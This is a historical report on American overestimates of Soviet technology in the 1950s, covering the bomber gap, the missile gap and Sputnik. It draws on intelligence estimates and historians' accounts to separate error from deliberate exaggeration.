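# Missile gap, bomber gap and other episodes of technological threat inflation

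## What counts as exaggerating a rival's technology?

Threat inflation is overstating the danger that a rival poses. Since the 1950s, American officials, politicians and commentators have several times announced that another country had pulled ahead in a decisive technology, or soon would, and the lead then turned out to be small or imaginary. The best-known case is the missile gap. In February 1960, American intelligence agencies projected in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs, able to carry a nuclear warhead between the two countries) on launchers by mid-1961. The historian Raymond Garthoff gives the true figure as four in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*.

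A similar alarm over Soviet bombers came first, in 1955, and another over Soviet space technology followed the launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. In the 1980s the alarm was over Japanese computers and chips, and more recently it has been over Chinese hypersonic weapons, quantum technology, 5G networks and artificial intelligence. One term may not fit all of these, because people exaggerate in quite different ways. A politician may repeat a figure he knows is false, an analyst may guess too high because he has no photographs, and an engineer may be right about the rival's machine but wrong about what it can do.

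### Error or intent

The political scientists Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create concern beyond what "a disinterested analysis would justify". They were thinking mainly of the Iraq war, and they concede that many scholars, including several of their own contributors, find the definition imperfect. One difficulty is that the word "attempt" leaves it unclear whether the definition covers someone who warns of 500 missiles because he mistakenly believes they exist, since he isn't trying to raise more concern than he thinks the facts justify.

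Brett Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, distinguishes more sharply between deliberate and sincere exaggeration. She objects that the usual definitions lump together leaders' misjudgments of a threat, fears that spread through a population without leaders' help, and deliberate exaggeration. She reserves "threat inflation" for knowing exaggeration and calls the sincere kind "threat emphasis", but grants that the two are hard to tell apart without knowing what the speaker intended. Most speakers never admit to exaggerating, but Dean Acheson, President Truman's secretary of state, later acknowledged that selling the danger of communism had sometimes required rhetoric "clearer than truth".

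This report uses "threat inflation" broadly, to mean overstating the danger a rival poses, whether by error or by intent. If the term required proof of intent, whether the bomber gap counted would depend on what a few Air Force officers privately believed, and there would be no term for the error itself, which can be measured. "Inflation" sounds like an accusation, but here it does not imply that anybody lied. That is a separate question, to be settled case by case.

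### The four claims inside a gap

A "gap" is a claimed lead of a rival over one's own country, present or projected. Anyone who announces one makes four claims at once:

1. Possession: the rival has the technology.
2. Quantity: the rival has it in numbers that matter, or soon will.
3. Lead: the rival is ahead of one's own country.
4. Consequence: the lead would do grave harm.

Each can be true while the next is false. The Soviet Union had an ICBM, which it first tested in August 1957, but it did not have the missile in quantity. Garthoff recounts that this was because its leaders decided to wait for a better second-generation missile before deploying more than a handful of the bulky first one. Quantity also depends on what one counts. A missile with no launcher (a site or device from which to fire it) is of little use in an opening attack, but according to an internal CIA history (1975),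 the estimators did not begin to rank the number of launchers above the total number of missiles until late 1959.

A large force does not always amount to a lead, as Soviet medium bombers show. The Soviet Union built more of them than American analysts had at first expected, and the agencies counted about 1,050 of the main jet type in its long-range air force in mid-1959. With few exceptions, though, these aircraft could reach the United States only on one-way missions, so the size of the fleet was a poor guide to which country could better strike the other's homeland. A claim that one country is ahead is meaningless unless it specifies the capability being compared, and much of the argument over any gap is about which capability to choose.

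The intelligence agencies considered a case in which a large Soviet missile lead would not be decisive. An advance copy of their February 1960 conclusions, which survives in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, calculates the effects of a Soviet force of 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961, at least twice what any agency thought likely. Such a force would have had a very high chance of severely damaging American bomber bases and missile sites that were not protected against blast. Moscow would still have had to expect retaliation from bombers already in the air, some of the protected missile sites, and aircraft carriers and submarines at sea. The document concluded that Soviet planners would not regard this as "decisive military superiority". The head of Air Force intelligence dissented from that sentence. He and his colleagues had the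 same figures but disagreed about what Soviet leaders would try to do with such a force, which a count of missiles could not settle.

Abbot Smith, for many years deputy head of the CIA office that drafted intelligence estimates, distinguishes gross from net capabilities in *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence*. A gross capability is what a country could do if nobody opposed it, and a net capability is what it could achieve against the opposition it would meet. For example, the statement that China could support 150,000 troops in Indochina describes a gross capability, while the statement that it could take the island of Quemoy if only Chinese Nationalist forces defended it describes a net one. Claims about whether a rival has a weapon, or how many it has, concern gross capabilities, but judging whether the rival is ahead, and what would follow from that, also requires assessing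 one's own forces.

Superiors warned American intelligence officers not to assess their own side's policy, and held that only commanders should judge how a clash would go. As a result, Smith complained, no national estimate covered how a Soviet invasion of Western Europe would fare against the defenders. Policymakers needed such a judgement anyway and sometimes made it themselves, "off the cuff". By 1960 the rule had loosened enough for the agencies to calculate the damage that Soviet missiles might do to American bases. But describing the rival in detail and leaving the comparison to the reader does little to prevent mistaken claims of a gap, because those claims depend on the comparison.

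### National Intelligence Estimates

The Cold War cases centre on National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), judgements agreed by the US intelligence agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2010) ranks them as the highest and most formal level of strategic analysis the agencies produce, and quotes a participant who insisted that they are considered judgements about the likely course of events, not predictions.

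National Intelligence Estimates took their present form in late 1950. From then until 1973 the CIA's Office of National Estimates, headed for most of that time by Sherman Kent, wrote the drafts. The CIA's early directors accepted that the Army, the Navy and the Air Force would each have primary responsibility for intelligence in its own field. Through most of the 1950s the figures on Soviet forces came largely from the three services, though the CIA's drafters could amend them. A board of agency heads then approved the text. The participants in the February 1960 estimate were the CIA; the intelligence branches of the State Department, the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and the Joint Staff; the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications; and the Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for nuclear weapons. The FBI abstained because the subject lay outside its jurisdiction.

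An agency that disagrees with the main text can record a dissent, usually in a footnote. The February 1960 text projects 120 Soviet heavy bombers for mid-1964, counting only the type that could strike the United States and return. In footnotes, the Air Force put the number at 200 and the Army put it at 75. The Army argued that output of the main type had fallen since 1957, and that the near-term growth the other agencies expected would require that trend to reverse for no apparent reason. Someone who read only the main text would not have seen that the agencies' figures differed by a factor of nearly three.

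### What a rival could build, will probably build and might build at worst

Suppose a rival has one shipyard that can launch four submarines of a new type each year. It launched one last year. Nobody is sure whether a second yard of the same size is being converted to build them too.

A *capability estimate* describes what the rival could build if it chose to. The one known yard, working at full rate for five years, could build twenty submarines. A *likely-programme estimate* describes what the rival will probably build. Analysts put this at about seven, based on last year's single launch, the naval budget and the number of crews in training. A *worst-case estimate* describes the most threatening outcome that the analysts judge possible. They put this at forty by assuming that the second yard is real and ready now, and that neither yard ever has a delay.

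All three answers are honest and rest on the same evidence. They become misleading when someone who wasn't part of the discussion hears only that the rival "will have" forty submarines, or twenty.

Each number also rests on a different kind of reasoning. Smith thought that stating what a country can do was close to a teachable technique, whereas predicting what it will do took "knowledge, judgment, experience, divination, and luck". The February 1960 estimate acknowledged in its foreword that its critical feature was a judgement of Soviet force goals, meaning what Moscow wanted. The agencies generally agreed that the Soviet Union had the factories and the skill to build the much larger missile force that the Air Force expected, but they disagreed about whether it would do so.

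Garthoff writes that between 1946 and 1952 the agencies issued a series of worst-case estimates of a Soviet attack on the West. These usually placed the attack one and a half to two years ahead, and as the years passed the date kept moving later, staying the same distance away. He adds that nobody ever directly asked policymakers whether they wanted to prepare for the most likely threat or the most dangerous one. Analysts often made that choice for them and leaned towards the worst plausible case, because they thought underestimating the threat could be disastrous, while overestimating it would only mean some excess insurance.

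The wording of intelligence estimates was supposed to distinguish what was possible from what was probable. Smith's *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* describes the code that Kent tried to impose, in which "possible" expresses no judgement of likelihood, only that something is worth bearing in mind, while "probable" means a chance of about 60 or 65 per cent. But Smith wrote that senior readers pay little heed to qualifications, and that they denounce an estimate as completely wrong if something "probable" fails to happen.

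### Wrong, and reasonable or not

Such readers are being unfair by Kent's scale. If "probable" means 60 per cent, about four in ten such judgements should turn out wrong, and a service whose "probable" events always happened would be misusing the word. A single failure is hard to interpret. The odds may really have been 60 per cent, or the event may never have had a chance, in which case the estimate was much worse than it looked. Washington may also have read the estimate and prevented the event by acting on it.

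Between 1955 and 1962 the agencies wrote some 150 reviews of their own past estimates, which Jim Marchio (2016) describes in *How Good Is Your Batting Average*. Most of the reviewers found the main conclusions valid, but they gave no percentages, and Marchio could find no common standard behind their judgments. According to one review, of a decade of estimates on India, some forecasts may have been good when made and failed only because American policy then changed, possibly because of the forecasts. The agencies let the reviews lapse, to Kent's relief.

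Smith applied the same caution to the missile gap. He admitted that the estimates were wrong, but said there had been "virtually no hard information" beyond the fact of a successful test. The numbers, he said, were probably based mainly on the opinion of American missile experts about how many ICBMs a country could manufacture in a given time after such a test. Lacking better evidence, analysts had used an estimate of what the Soviet Union could build as an estimate of what it was likely to build. Smith also attributed the few projections of Soviet weapons that proved precisely correct more to luck than to wisdom.

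Some realist scholars stress how little states can know of each other's intentions. According to Thrall and Cramer, these scholars argue that hindsight can show that somebody overstated a threat but not that the estimate was insincere or implausible when it was made, and that the limits of what was plausible at a given moment are mostly unknowable. If accepted in full, this view would excuse any estimate, however wild.

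Two practical tests of whether an overestimate counts as exaggeration are whether evidence against it already existed, and who had it, and whether people with access to the same evidence reached a different answer. During the missile gap, Army and Navy intelligence consistently gave lower figures than the CIA and the Air Force, and their figures were closer to the truth. This does not prove that the higher figures were unreasonable, since the Army and Navy may have been partly lucky, but it does show that the evidence did not require them. Experts can take a long time to agree on whether an error was reasonable. In September 1962 the agencies judged it unlikely that the Soviet Union would put strategic missiles in Cuba, an error on the low side. Kent defended the reasoning two years later, and Michael Douglas Smith was still disputing his defence in *The Perils of Analysis* (2007).

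We can ask three questions about each episode. What was claimed, by whom, and did the claim describe what the rival could do, would probably do or might do at worst? What was true? What could the person making the claim have known at the time? The difference between the first two answers is the size of the exaggeration, and the third helps in judging blame. That answer can differ within one episode, because a senator without access to secret reports could know less than a CIA analyst, and because new evidence arrives. A claim that the Soviet Union had a hundred ICBMs in the field was a poor guess in 1959, but satellite photographs taken during 1961 showed that there was no missile gap, and by the end of that year anyone who had seen them knew the claim was false.

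## Why did the United States think it was losing a bomber race in 1955?

At the start of the 1950s, American analysts saw no sign that the Soviet Union was building a heavy bomber, one that could strike the United States and return. The Soviet air force had concentrated on fighters and on light and medium bombers during the Second World War. Afterwards it flew medium bombers such as the Tu-4, a copy of the American B-29, and from 1954 a jet that Western forces code-named Badger. These lacked the range to strike most American targets and return. The United States already had the intercontinental B-36 in service and was developing a jet heavy bomber, the B-52.

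According to the CIA history *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, analysts expected the Soviet Union to catch up in stages, moving from the Tu-4 to something like the B-36 and then to an equivalent of the B-52, with mass production by the end of the decade. In 1954 intelligence agencies projected that the Soviets would have about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. They had little evidence, because Soviet police controls defeated most spying and foreigners saw new weapons mainly at parades, where Soviet officials chose what to show.

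### The flypast

At the May Day parade of 1954, the Soviet air force showed a four-engined jet, the Myasishchev M-4, which Western forces code-named Bison and thought roughly comparable to the B-52. At the Aviation Day display near Moscow in July 1955, according to the CIA history, apparently the same ten Bisons flew round the reviewing stand in different formations, and observers thought there were at least twenty. Analysts then made the usual allowance for aircraft under repair and concluded that the Soviet Union might own up to forty. Each step had a reasonable basis, but the ten were probably every Bison in existence, which would make the estimate up to four times the size of the actual fleet.

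Three Tu-95 Bears, which were propeller-driven heavy bombers, also appeared for the first time that July. Analysts now believed that two types of heavy bomber were in series production years ahead of schedule.

Later writers usually call the flypast a hoax, but their accounts of it differ. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012), treats it as a classic case of a display meant to make a force look bigger, and writes that ten Bears and Bisons passed six times and observers counted sixty. In another common version, ten Bisons passed and then came back with eight more, so that there seemed to be 28. The CIA's historians are more guarded, saying that people "subsequently attributed" the alarm to a Soviet deception. They place the Bison display on Aviation Day in one passage and on May Day 1955 in another.

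None of these accounts cites a Soviet order or a participant's testimony, so the case for a deliberate trick rests on the pattern of the flying. Circling is also an ordinary way to stretch an air show with few aircraft. The agencies did worry about being fooled. CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception* lists heavy bomber strength among five subjects on which they had checked their estimates for that risk.

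### How forty became eight hundred

Whether or not the flypast was a trick, it explains an error of only about thirty aircraft. The error of hundreds came from forecasting the future size of the fleet. Analysts had some evidence of which air regiments had received the new bombers and how many the factories were delivering each month. This evidence could not establish how large the fleet would be three or four years later, so they relied on judgements about what Soviet leaders would want.

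In March 1956, the agencies admitted in CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (1956) that they lacked the intelligence to project the future Soviet bomber force with satisfactory confidence. They assumed that Moscow would consider it mandatory to strengthen its ability to attack American nuclear forces, that it would have to rely mainly on aircraft until missiles were ready, and that it would therefore put substantial effort into long-range bombers. They projected that the force in service would grow from about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears to 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. They expected Soviet factories to build about 700 Bisons and 460 Bears to reach those numbers.

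The agencies described these as forces that the Soviet Union "could acquire, and which we believe it is likely to acquire". They therefore used the same numbers to estimate both what the Soviet Union could build and what it probably would build. They also listed developments that might prove them wrong, including a Soviet decision to concentrate on missiles, which is roughly what happened.

The table lists the main projections by date. The figures in the last two rows come from the *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, in which the president's son, then on the White House staff, compared the two documents. An SNIE is a special estimate written for a particular purpose.

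| Estimate | Date | Projected for | Soviet heavy bombers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIE 11-5-54 | 1954 | mid-1959 | about 100 (jets only) |
| NIE 11-56 | 6 March 1956 | mid-1959 | 700 (400 Bisons, 300 Bears) |
| NIE 11-4-56 | 1956 | mid-1960 | about 800 |
| SNIE 11-6-57 | 15 January 1957 | mid-1960 | 800 (500 Bisons, 300 Bears) |
| NIE 11-4-57 | 12 November 1957 | 1960 | 400–600, including tankers |
| NIE 11-4-58 | 23 December 1958 | 1960 | 100–200, including tankers |

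The often-repeated figure of 800 by 1960 comes from this series and evidently first appeared in NIE 11-4-56, the main estimate of 1956. CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957), a memorandum written that May by the agency's senior estimators, measured Soviet progress against that estimate. It restated their earlier judgement that there would probably be about 800 heavy bombers in operational units by mid-1960. The figure covered both types, including 300 Bears, and looks like the earlier projection of 700 by mid-1959 carried one year further. This differs from popular accounts, in which analysts extrapolated directly from 28 Bisons at the flypast to 800 Bisons.

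Army intelligence calculated in a footnote to the January 1957 estimate, CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the Continental US in Mid-1960* (1957), that the Soviet Union would have to add more than ten Bisons a month to go from 40 in October 1956 to 500 in mid-1960. The evidence showed two or three a month, a rate that had been roughly constant for some time and would bring the force to about 180. The other agencies replied, in effect, that the Soviet Union would need about 800 bombers in a general war and could produce them if it assigned more factories to the work.

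The Army proposed a range of 180 to 500 Bisons and 240 to 300 Bears instead of a single figure. Even the low end, 420 aircraft, was far too high. But the Army had the same evidence as the other agencies and found that it did not support the figure of 800, so the agencies could have known by January 1957 that this figure was doubtful.

The same document shows how a warning about the projected Soviet force became less prominent. In March 1956 all the agencies warned in the foreword that they could not say with confidence that the Soviet Union would have that force. Ten months later the warning appeared only in a footnote, and the State Department, the Army, the Navy and the Joint Staff's intelligence office wanted it restored to the text.

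According to the CIA history, the Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons, and about half of them had left service as bombers by the end of the 1960s. Some aviation references put the total nearer 125. About 100 Bears stayed in service throughout the Cold War. By mid-1961, U.S. intelligence agencies estimated the whole Soviet heavy bomber force at about 150.

### The trouble with the Bison

One reason for the small numbers was that the Bison could not fly far enough. Soviet bombers had no bases near the United States, while American bombers could use bases in allied countries around the Soviet Union. In 1956 the agencies thought that Soviet bombers would have to use forward airfields, such as those in the Arctic or on the Chukotski Peninsula opposite Alaska. Even the longer-range Bear would need those airfields to hit any but the most northerly American targets and return, unless it refuelled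 in the air.

The Bison depended more heavily on refuelling. In the January 1957 estimate, the agencies judged that a force of 500 Bisons would need some 350 tankers, but they knew of no tankers in Soviet units and no factory making them. They doubted that the Soviet Union would build that many, but thought 150 feasible. With one refuelling, a Bison flying from Chukotski could reach as far as Los Angeles and Detroit and return, according to a CIA briefing from these years.

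American analysts expected Soviet planners to spend heavily to correct the Bison's short range, though they could have read it as a reason for Moscow to give up on the aircraft. The Soviet leadership apparently never thought the Bison satisfactory, and by the late 1950s it had decided to concentrate on ICBMs. The United States was building a large bomber force, which may have made a large Soviet one seem natural to the analysts. That would be mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival will decide as one's own side would, although the assumption is never stated in those terms in the estimates.

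### Symington's hearings

Senator Stuart Symington, a Missouri Democrat who had been the first secretary of the Air Force and hoped to become president, brought the alarm to the public in 1956 with three months of hearings on air power. According to Krepon, the hearings concluded that the Soviet Union had more "B-52 class" bombers than the United States, and that Moscow would gain strategic superiority in the air between 1958 and 1960 unless the Air Force received more money. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, testified that from 1958 on the Soviet Union would be stronger and might therefore feel that it should attack.

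The "B-52 class" category left out the B-36s, which could already cross oceans, and the B-47 medium jets, which could operate from overseas bases. Counting only the newest heavy jets made the new Soviet fleet seem ahead when both sides had few such planes.

LeMay's forecast was broadly in line with the secret estimate of March 1956, which projected that the Soviet Union would have 700 heavy bombers by mid-1959, but he left out the agencies' admission that they could not be confident of that number. The columnist Stewart Alsop told newspaper readers that the Soviets would soon have a commanding lead. Henry Kissinger, then a young academic, reported in a 1957 book that the consensus among Air Force witnesses was that the Soviet long-range force would outnumber the American one by 1959. Congress voted the Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested.

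### What the U-2 photographed

Eisenhower doubted the gap but had no evidence against it. In November 1954 two of his scientific advisers, James Killian and Edwin Land, had written to Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, urging him to take up a proposal for a spy plane that could fly too high for Soviet fighters to reach. This led to the U-2, which cruised at over 70,000 feet, according to the National Security Archive. Lockheed built the first 20 for about $19 million. The first one took off by accident on 1 August 1955, weeks after the flypast, during what Invention & Technology's *U-2* describes as a taxi test.

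The U-2 first crossed the Soviet Union on 4 July 1956. It photographed Leningrad's shipyards, for evidence of new submarines, and major military airfields, for a count of Bison bombers, according to the Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)*. The next day's flight looked for bombers again. By 10 July the aircraft had made eight flights beyond the Iron Curtain, five of them over the Soviet Union. The Air Force had claimed that the Soviet Union had almost 100 Bisons, but the photographs showed none at nine long-range bomber bases. *The End of the Bomber Gap*, the CIA's account of these findings, comes from the agency's history of the programme by Pedlow and Welzenbach (1992), *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance*.

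Martin Knutson, one of the pilots, gave a quite different account in an interview in the National Security Archive. He recalled coming upon an airfield packed with Bisons and believing he had proved the bomber gap existed. According to the fuller text in *U-2 Pilots*, he later learned that he had photographed far more than a sample of the Soviet force. He gave no exact count and placed the flight in 1957, at what he called "the so-called Engels airfield". Popular accounts date the flight to 9 July 1956, place the airfield near Leningrad and put the number of aircraft at 30.

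His story contradicts the CIA's if that date is right, but the two are consistent if his own date is right. In early 1956 the agencies believed that Soviet long-range bombers had about 25 home bases. If a hundred Bisons had been spread evenly among them, about three dozen would have been at the nine bases that the U-2 photographed, so finding none was strong evidence against the Air Force's figure. A fleet of 30 or 40 could still have been parked on a single field elsewhere. The CIA's account deserves more weight for July 1956, because it presumably draws on mission records, while Knutson was speaking from memory decades later. Analysts had projected 700 heavy bombers four months before the first U-2 flight over Soviet territory, so the dates do not fit the popular claim that they reached their huge forecasts by multiplying Knutson's 30 aircraft by the number of Soviet bases.

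### Why the estimates stayed high until the end of 1957

The photographs proved that the Soviet Union had fewer bombers than the Air Force claimed but, as the Cold War Museum account notes, did not rule out that it would build more. The projection of 800 bombers had never depended on the number already in service.

Secrecy slowed the correction as well. The CIA kept the U-2 photographs in a secure room that only people in designated posts could enter, so many analysts who might have used them never saw them. Its security office also barred analysts from using U-2 information in CIA publications. When the CIA issued lower figures for Bison production in November 1956 without giving a source, some members of Congress suspected that either the Air Force had inflated the old figures to get more money or the White House had ordered the new ones to save money. Officials who knew the real reason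 could not disclose it. The White House did use the U-2 evidence privately to turn down Air Force requests for extra B-52s.

The estimators' procedures added further delay. Their memorandum of May 1957 put the force at 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears, against the roughly 90 and 130 that the agencies had projected for that summer. The estimators conceded that the Soviet programme had "again lagged" and that the figure of 800 was now in question, but they advised against correcting it at once. There were inconclusive signs that Bison output was rising, and a few more months of evidence might show what the future force would look like. They also disliked revising the bomber figures separately from the submarine and missile estimates, on a subject they called "critical and contentious". They proposed starting early on the next annual estimate instead.

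That estimate, the CIA's *Main Trends in Soviet Capabilities and Policies, 1957-1962* (1957), appeared in November. It lowered the projection for 1960 to between 400 and 600, and the services disagreed about the figures. John Eisenhower noted that the Air Force took them to cover bombers alone, the Army and the Joint Staff thought them too high, and the Navy accepted only the bottom of the range.

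The agencies returned to the question in two special estimates in March and June 1958, according to a National Archives list. That December, in CIA's *Main Trends in Soviet Capabilities and Policies, 1958-1963* (1958), they judged that Moscow had probably decided within the last year or so not to rapidly build up its existing heavy bombers, and they cut the projection for 1960 to between 100 and 200. They also estimated there that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs in 1962.

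## How far ahead in space was the Soviet Union after Sputnik?

The Soviet Union put Sputnik 1 into orbit on 4 October 1957, fourteen months before the forecast of 500 Soviet missiles, and the launch made such numbers believable. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017), an article for the CIA's journal, describes the satellite as an aluminium sphere 22 inches across that sent out a steady radio beep. Both superpowers had promised a satellite for the International Geophysical Year, a research programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958.

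The rocket that launched Sputnik was a modified test version of the R-7, the first Soviet ICBM, which had made its first successful long-range flight only six weeks earlier. Many Americans therefore took the satellite as proof that the Soviet Union could now strike their cities. According to a NASA history, Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, said that the Russians "beyond a doubt" had the ultimate weapon.

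### What the rocket could and could not do

Sputnik proved that Soviet engineers had a far more powerful rocket than any the United States had ready. The R-7 produced nearly 900,000 pounds of thrust at liftoff. The US Army's Redstone missile produced about 75,000 pounds, and the first stage of Vanguard, the Navy's satellite launcher, produced less than 30,000. As a result, the early Soviet satellites were much heavier than the American ones.

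| Satellite | Launch | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik 1 | 4 October 1957 | 184 lb (84 kg) | orbit |
| Sputnik 2 | 3 November 1957 | 1,118 lb (508 kg) | orbit, with the dog Laika |
| Vanguard TV-3 | 6 December 1957 | 3.25 lb (1.5 kg) | exploded on the launch pad |
| Explorer 1 (US Army) | 31 January 1958 | 31 lb (14 kg) | orbit |
| Vanguard 1 | 17 March 1958 | 3.25 lb (1.5 kg) | orbit |

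Some Americans at first doubted the weight the Soviet Union had published for Sputnik. Eisenhower told the National Security Council (1957) on 10 October that, according to a senior Soviet scientist, someone had put a decimal point in the wrong place. The published weight was correct, and within a month the Soviet Union had launched a payload six times as heavy.

The R-7 was so large because it had to carry a hydrogen warhead that weighed more than five tonnes with its casing. By the time the Americans settled the design of Atlas, their first ICBM, their bomb designers had promised a much lighter warhead, so a smaller rocket would do. Soviet rockets could therefore lift more partly because Soviet warhead design was less advanced.

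Unlike a satellite launcher, a missile also has to bring its payload back through the atmosphere intact and close to a target. Five days after the launch, Eisenhower (1957) accepted in *The President's News Conference* that the Russians had "very powerful thrust in their rocketry" and called that important, but said that nobody could judge their missile's usefulness in war without knowing its accuracy. He also noted the Soviet claim of a successful re-entry, which was false. Historians later learned that the dummy warheads on the R-7's flights of August and September 1957 had broken up on the way down, and that Soviet engineers had to redesign the nose cone.

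A satellite's weight did not measure scientific strength either. Sputnik 1 was a simple substitute for a much heavier research satellite that was running late, and its radio lasted about three weeks. Vanguard 1, at a fiftieth of the weight, transmitted for more than seven years. Explorer 1 carried a radiation detector that James Van Allen's group had built for a later Vanguard. The detector led to the discovery of the belts of charged particles around the Earth. A single satellite was also no evidence of how many missiles the Soviet Union had or would build, which the later estimates got wrong.

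### Why the Army's rocket did not go first

The United States could probably have launched a satellite before the Soviet Union. According to NASA's *Selecting a Satellite Plan*, a Defense Department committee under the engineer Homer Stewart compared two main plans in the summer of 1955. The Army's team under Wernher von Braun, who had developed Germany's V-2 missile, proposed to orbit a five-pound satellite using a Redstone missile topped with small solid-fuel rockets. The Naval Research Laboratory proposed a new launcher, based on its Viking research rocket, for a forty-pound satellite with miniature instruments and an excellent tracking system.

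Three members chose the Navy's plan, and two, including Stewart, chose the Army's. The remaining two said they were not missile experts and sided with the majority. An eighth member was ill that day and, according to rumour, later said he would have voted for the Army. The majority thought the Navy's design was more useful for science and easier to develop further, and wanted to keep the satellite from interfering with missile work. Clifford Furnas, the other dissenter, said that the committee would have liked to combine the Army's rocket with the Navy's instruments, but that no service would help a project that another would get credit for.

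The Army appealed the committee's choice of the Navy. General Leslie Simon warned that the Soviet Union might be ready to launch a satellite by January 1957 and said that the Army could launch one by then. Milton Rosen of the Navy team privately expected to need thirty months, but under pressure from the Army's competition he promised a launch in eighteen. The committee confirmed its choice, and the launch took exactly the thirty months Rosen had expected.

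On 20 September 1956, von Braun's team tested a Jupiter-C, a Redstone with extra stages, which rose 682 miles and travelled 3,350 miles. According to Spaceline's *Jupiter C Fact Sheet*, the fourth stage held sand instead of fuel to keep the Army from "accidentally" orbiting something before Vanguard. Invention & Technology's *How America Chose Not To Beat Sputnik Into Space* calls the rocket almost identical to the one that launched Explorer 1 sixteen months later. In May 1956, officials had refused to make the Army's rocket even a backup, because Vanguard seemed to be going well.

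Ryan and Keeley write that Eisenhower accepted the slower plan because he wanted to keep military technology out of Soviet sight, protect the missile programme from distraction, and use a peaceful satellite to establish that any nation was free to fly over another in space, which would later make spy satellites acceptable. NASA's history disputes part of this, saying that secrecy played little role in the committee's discussions. The Army's rocket would have put the United States in orbit first, but the Soviet Union would still have been able to lift more. Simon's own figures for a January 1957 launch gave a payload of only six to eighteen pounds.

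### How much of a surprise was it?

In December 1955 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could launch a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 they estimated that it could do so that year. Some officials also foresaw the effect on opinion. Nelson Rockefeller, then an adviser to Eisenhower, wrote in May 1955 that the prestige at stake made the satellite "a race that we cannot afford to lose". Ryan and Keeley conclude that Sputnik did not surprise the government and was not an intelligence failure.

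Their journal belongs to the agency they are defending, and others are less generous. Vince Houghton, a historian of intelligence, says in Code and Dagger's *CIA to Release New Sputnik Documents* (2017) that agencies sometimes write such accounts to cover themselves. National Security Archive's *Starting to Crack a Hard Target* (2020) counts Sputnik and the first ICBM tests among the Soviet breakthroughs that the United States missed. The documents support a middle view. The CIA had warned that a satellite was possible but could not name a date, and after Moscow announced its ICBM test in August, the agency's deputy director could neither confirm nor deny it to Congress. A CIA review in 1958 admitted that the agencies had said the Soviet Union *could* orbit a satellite in 1957 but had never predicted that it *would*.

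Eisenhower's deputy secretary of defense, Donald Quarles, told the National Security Council that Soviet long-range rocketry was more advanced than officials had thought, though they had always believed the Soviet Union could launch a satellite. Later, George Kistiakowsky, a chemist advising the White House, judged that the Soviet Union was about a year ahead in ICBMs, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*.

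### Who panicked?

Polls suggest that the American public reacted to Sputnik more mildly than the usual story of panic. The social psychologist Donald Michael reviewed them a year later for *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958), from the International Affairs Seminars of Washington. The Opinion Research Corporation found that 13 per cent of its sample thought the country had fallen dangerously behind, 36 per cent thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46 per cent thought it was at least level with the Soviet Union. A newspaper poll in Minnesota found that 65 per cent expected an American satellite within thirty days. Gallup found that 60 per cent expected the United States to make the next great advance, and that only half of a sample in Washington and Chicago saw a blow to American prestige.

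This confidence rested on little knowledge. In a Baltimore survey, only about 17 per cent of respondents had a realistic idea of what a satellite was, and the many newspaper articles after the launch barely changed that. Michael concluded that if there was any trauma, it was in Washington, where leaders mistook the volume of press coverage for the state of public opinion.

The press and Congress drew broad conclusions from one rocket. Robert Hotz, the editor of *Aviation Week*, wrote that a country recently far behind in science now at least equalled the United States and perhaps surpassed it. Eisenhower told reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota" and that the Russians had "put one small ball in the air". His critics took this to mean he was out of touch. Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, mocked his promise of a better American satellite by suggesting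 that it might have chrome trim, and began planning a Senate investigation. As with the bombers, Eisenhower had reassuring evidence from the U-2 that he would not reveal, and in November he rejected Allen Dulles's suggestion that he publish it.

His argument was weaker on the political damage, which he conceded was "possibly true". Opinion abroad moved more than opinion at home. The Globalist's *America and Sputnik* cites a Gallup survey in which American prestige fell in six of seven foreign cities. The United States Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957) reported that allies were worried about a shift in military power and that Soviet propaganda had become much more credible. If the satellite was meant to win prestige, the Soviet lead had some value even though it posed no new military threat by itself.

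### What the government built in response

On 8 October Eisenhower asked for the Army's rocket to be made ready after all, but the order took a month to reach von Braun's arsenal. Vanguard's public explosion in December made the Army's launch more urgent, and Explorer 1 reached orbit less than four months after Sputnik 1. On 7 November Eisenhower named James Killian, who had helped start the U-2 programme, as his science adviser.

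Three larger measures followed in 1958:

- On 7 February the Defense Department created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to run advanced military research outside the rivalries of the services. It began with an appropriation of $520 million, much of it for space work.
- On 29 July Eisenhower signed the act creating NASA, a civilian space agency. It opened on 1 October with some 8,000 staff and a yearly budget of about $100 million inherited from its predecessor, an aeronautics research body, and took over much of ARPA's space work.
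- On 2 September he signed the National Defense Education Act, which authorised about $1 billion over four years, mostly for student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages.

Congress had debated federal aid to education for years without agreement, and Sputnik gave supporters a national security argument for it. The claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in science generally made all three measures much easier to pass, though none of them depended on it.

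### Were the Soviets racing to the Moon?

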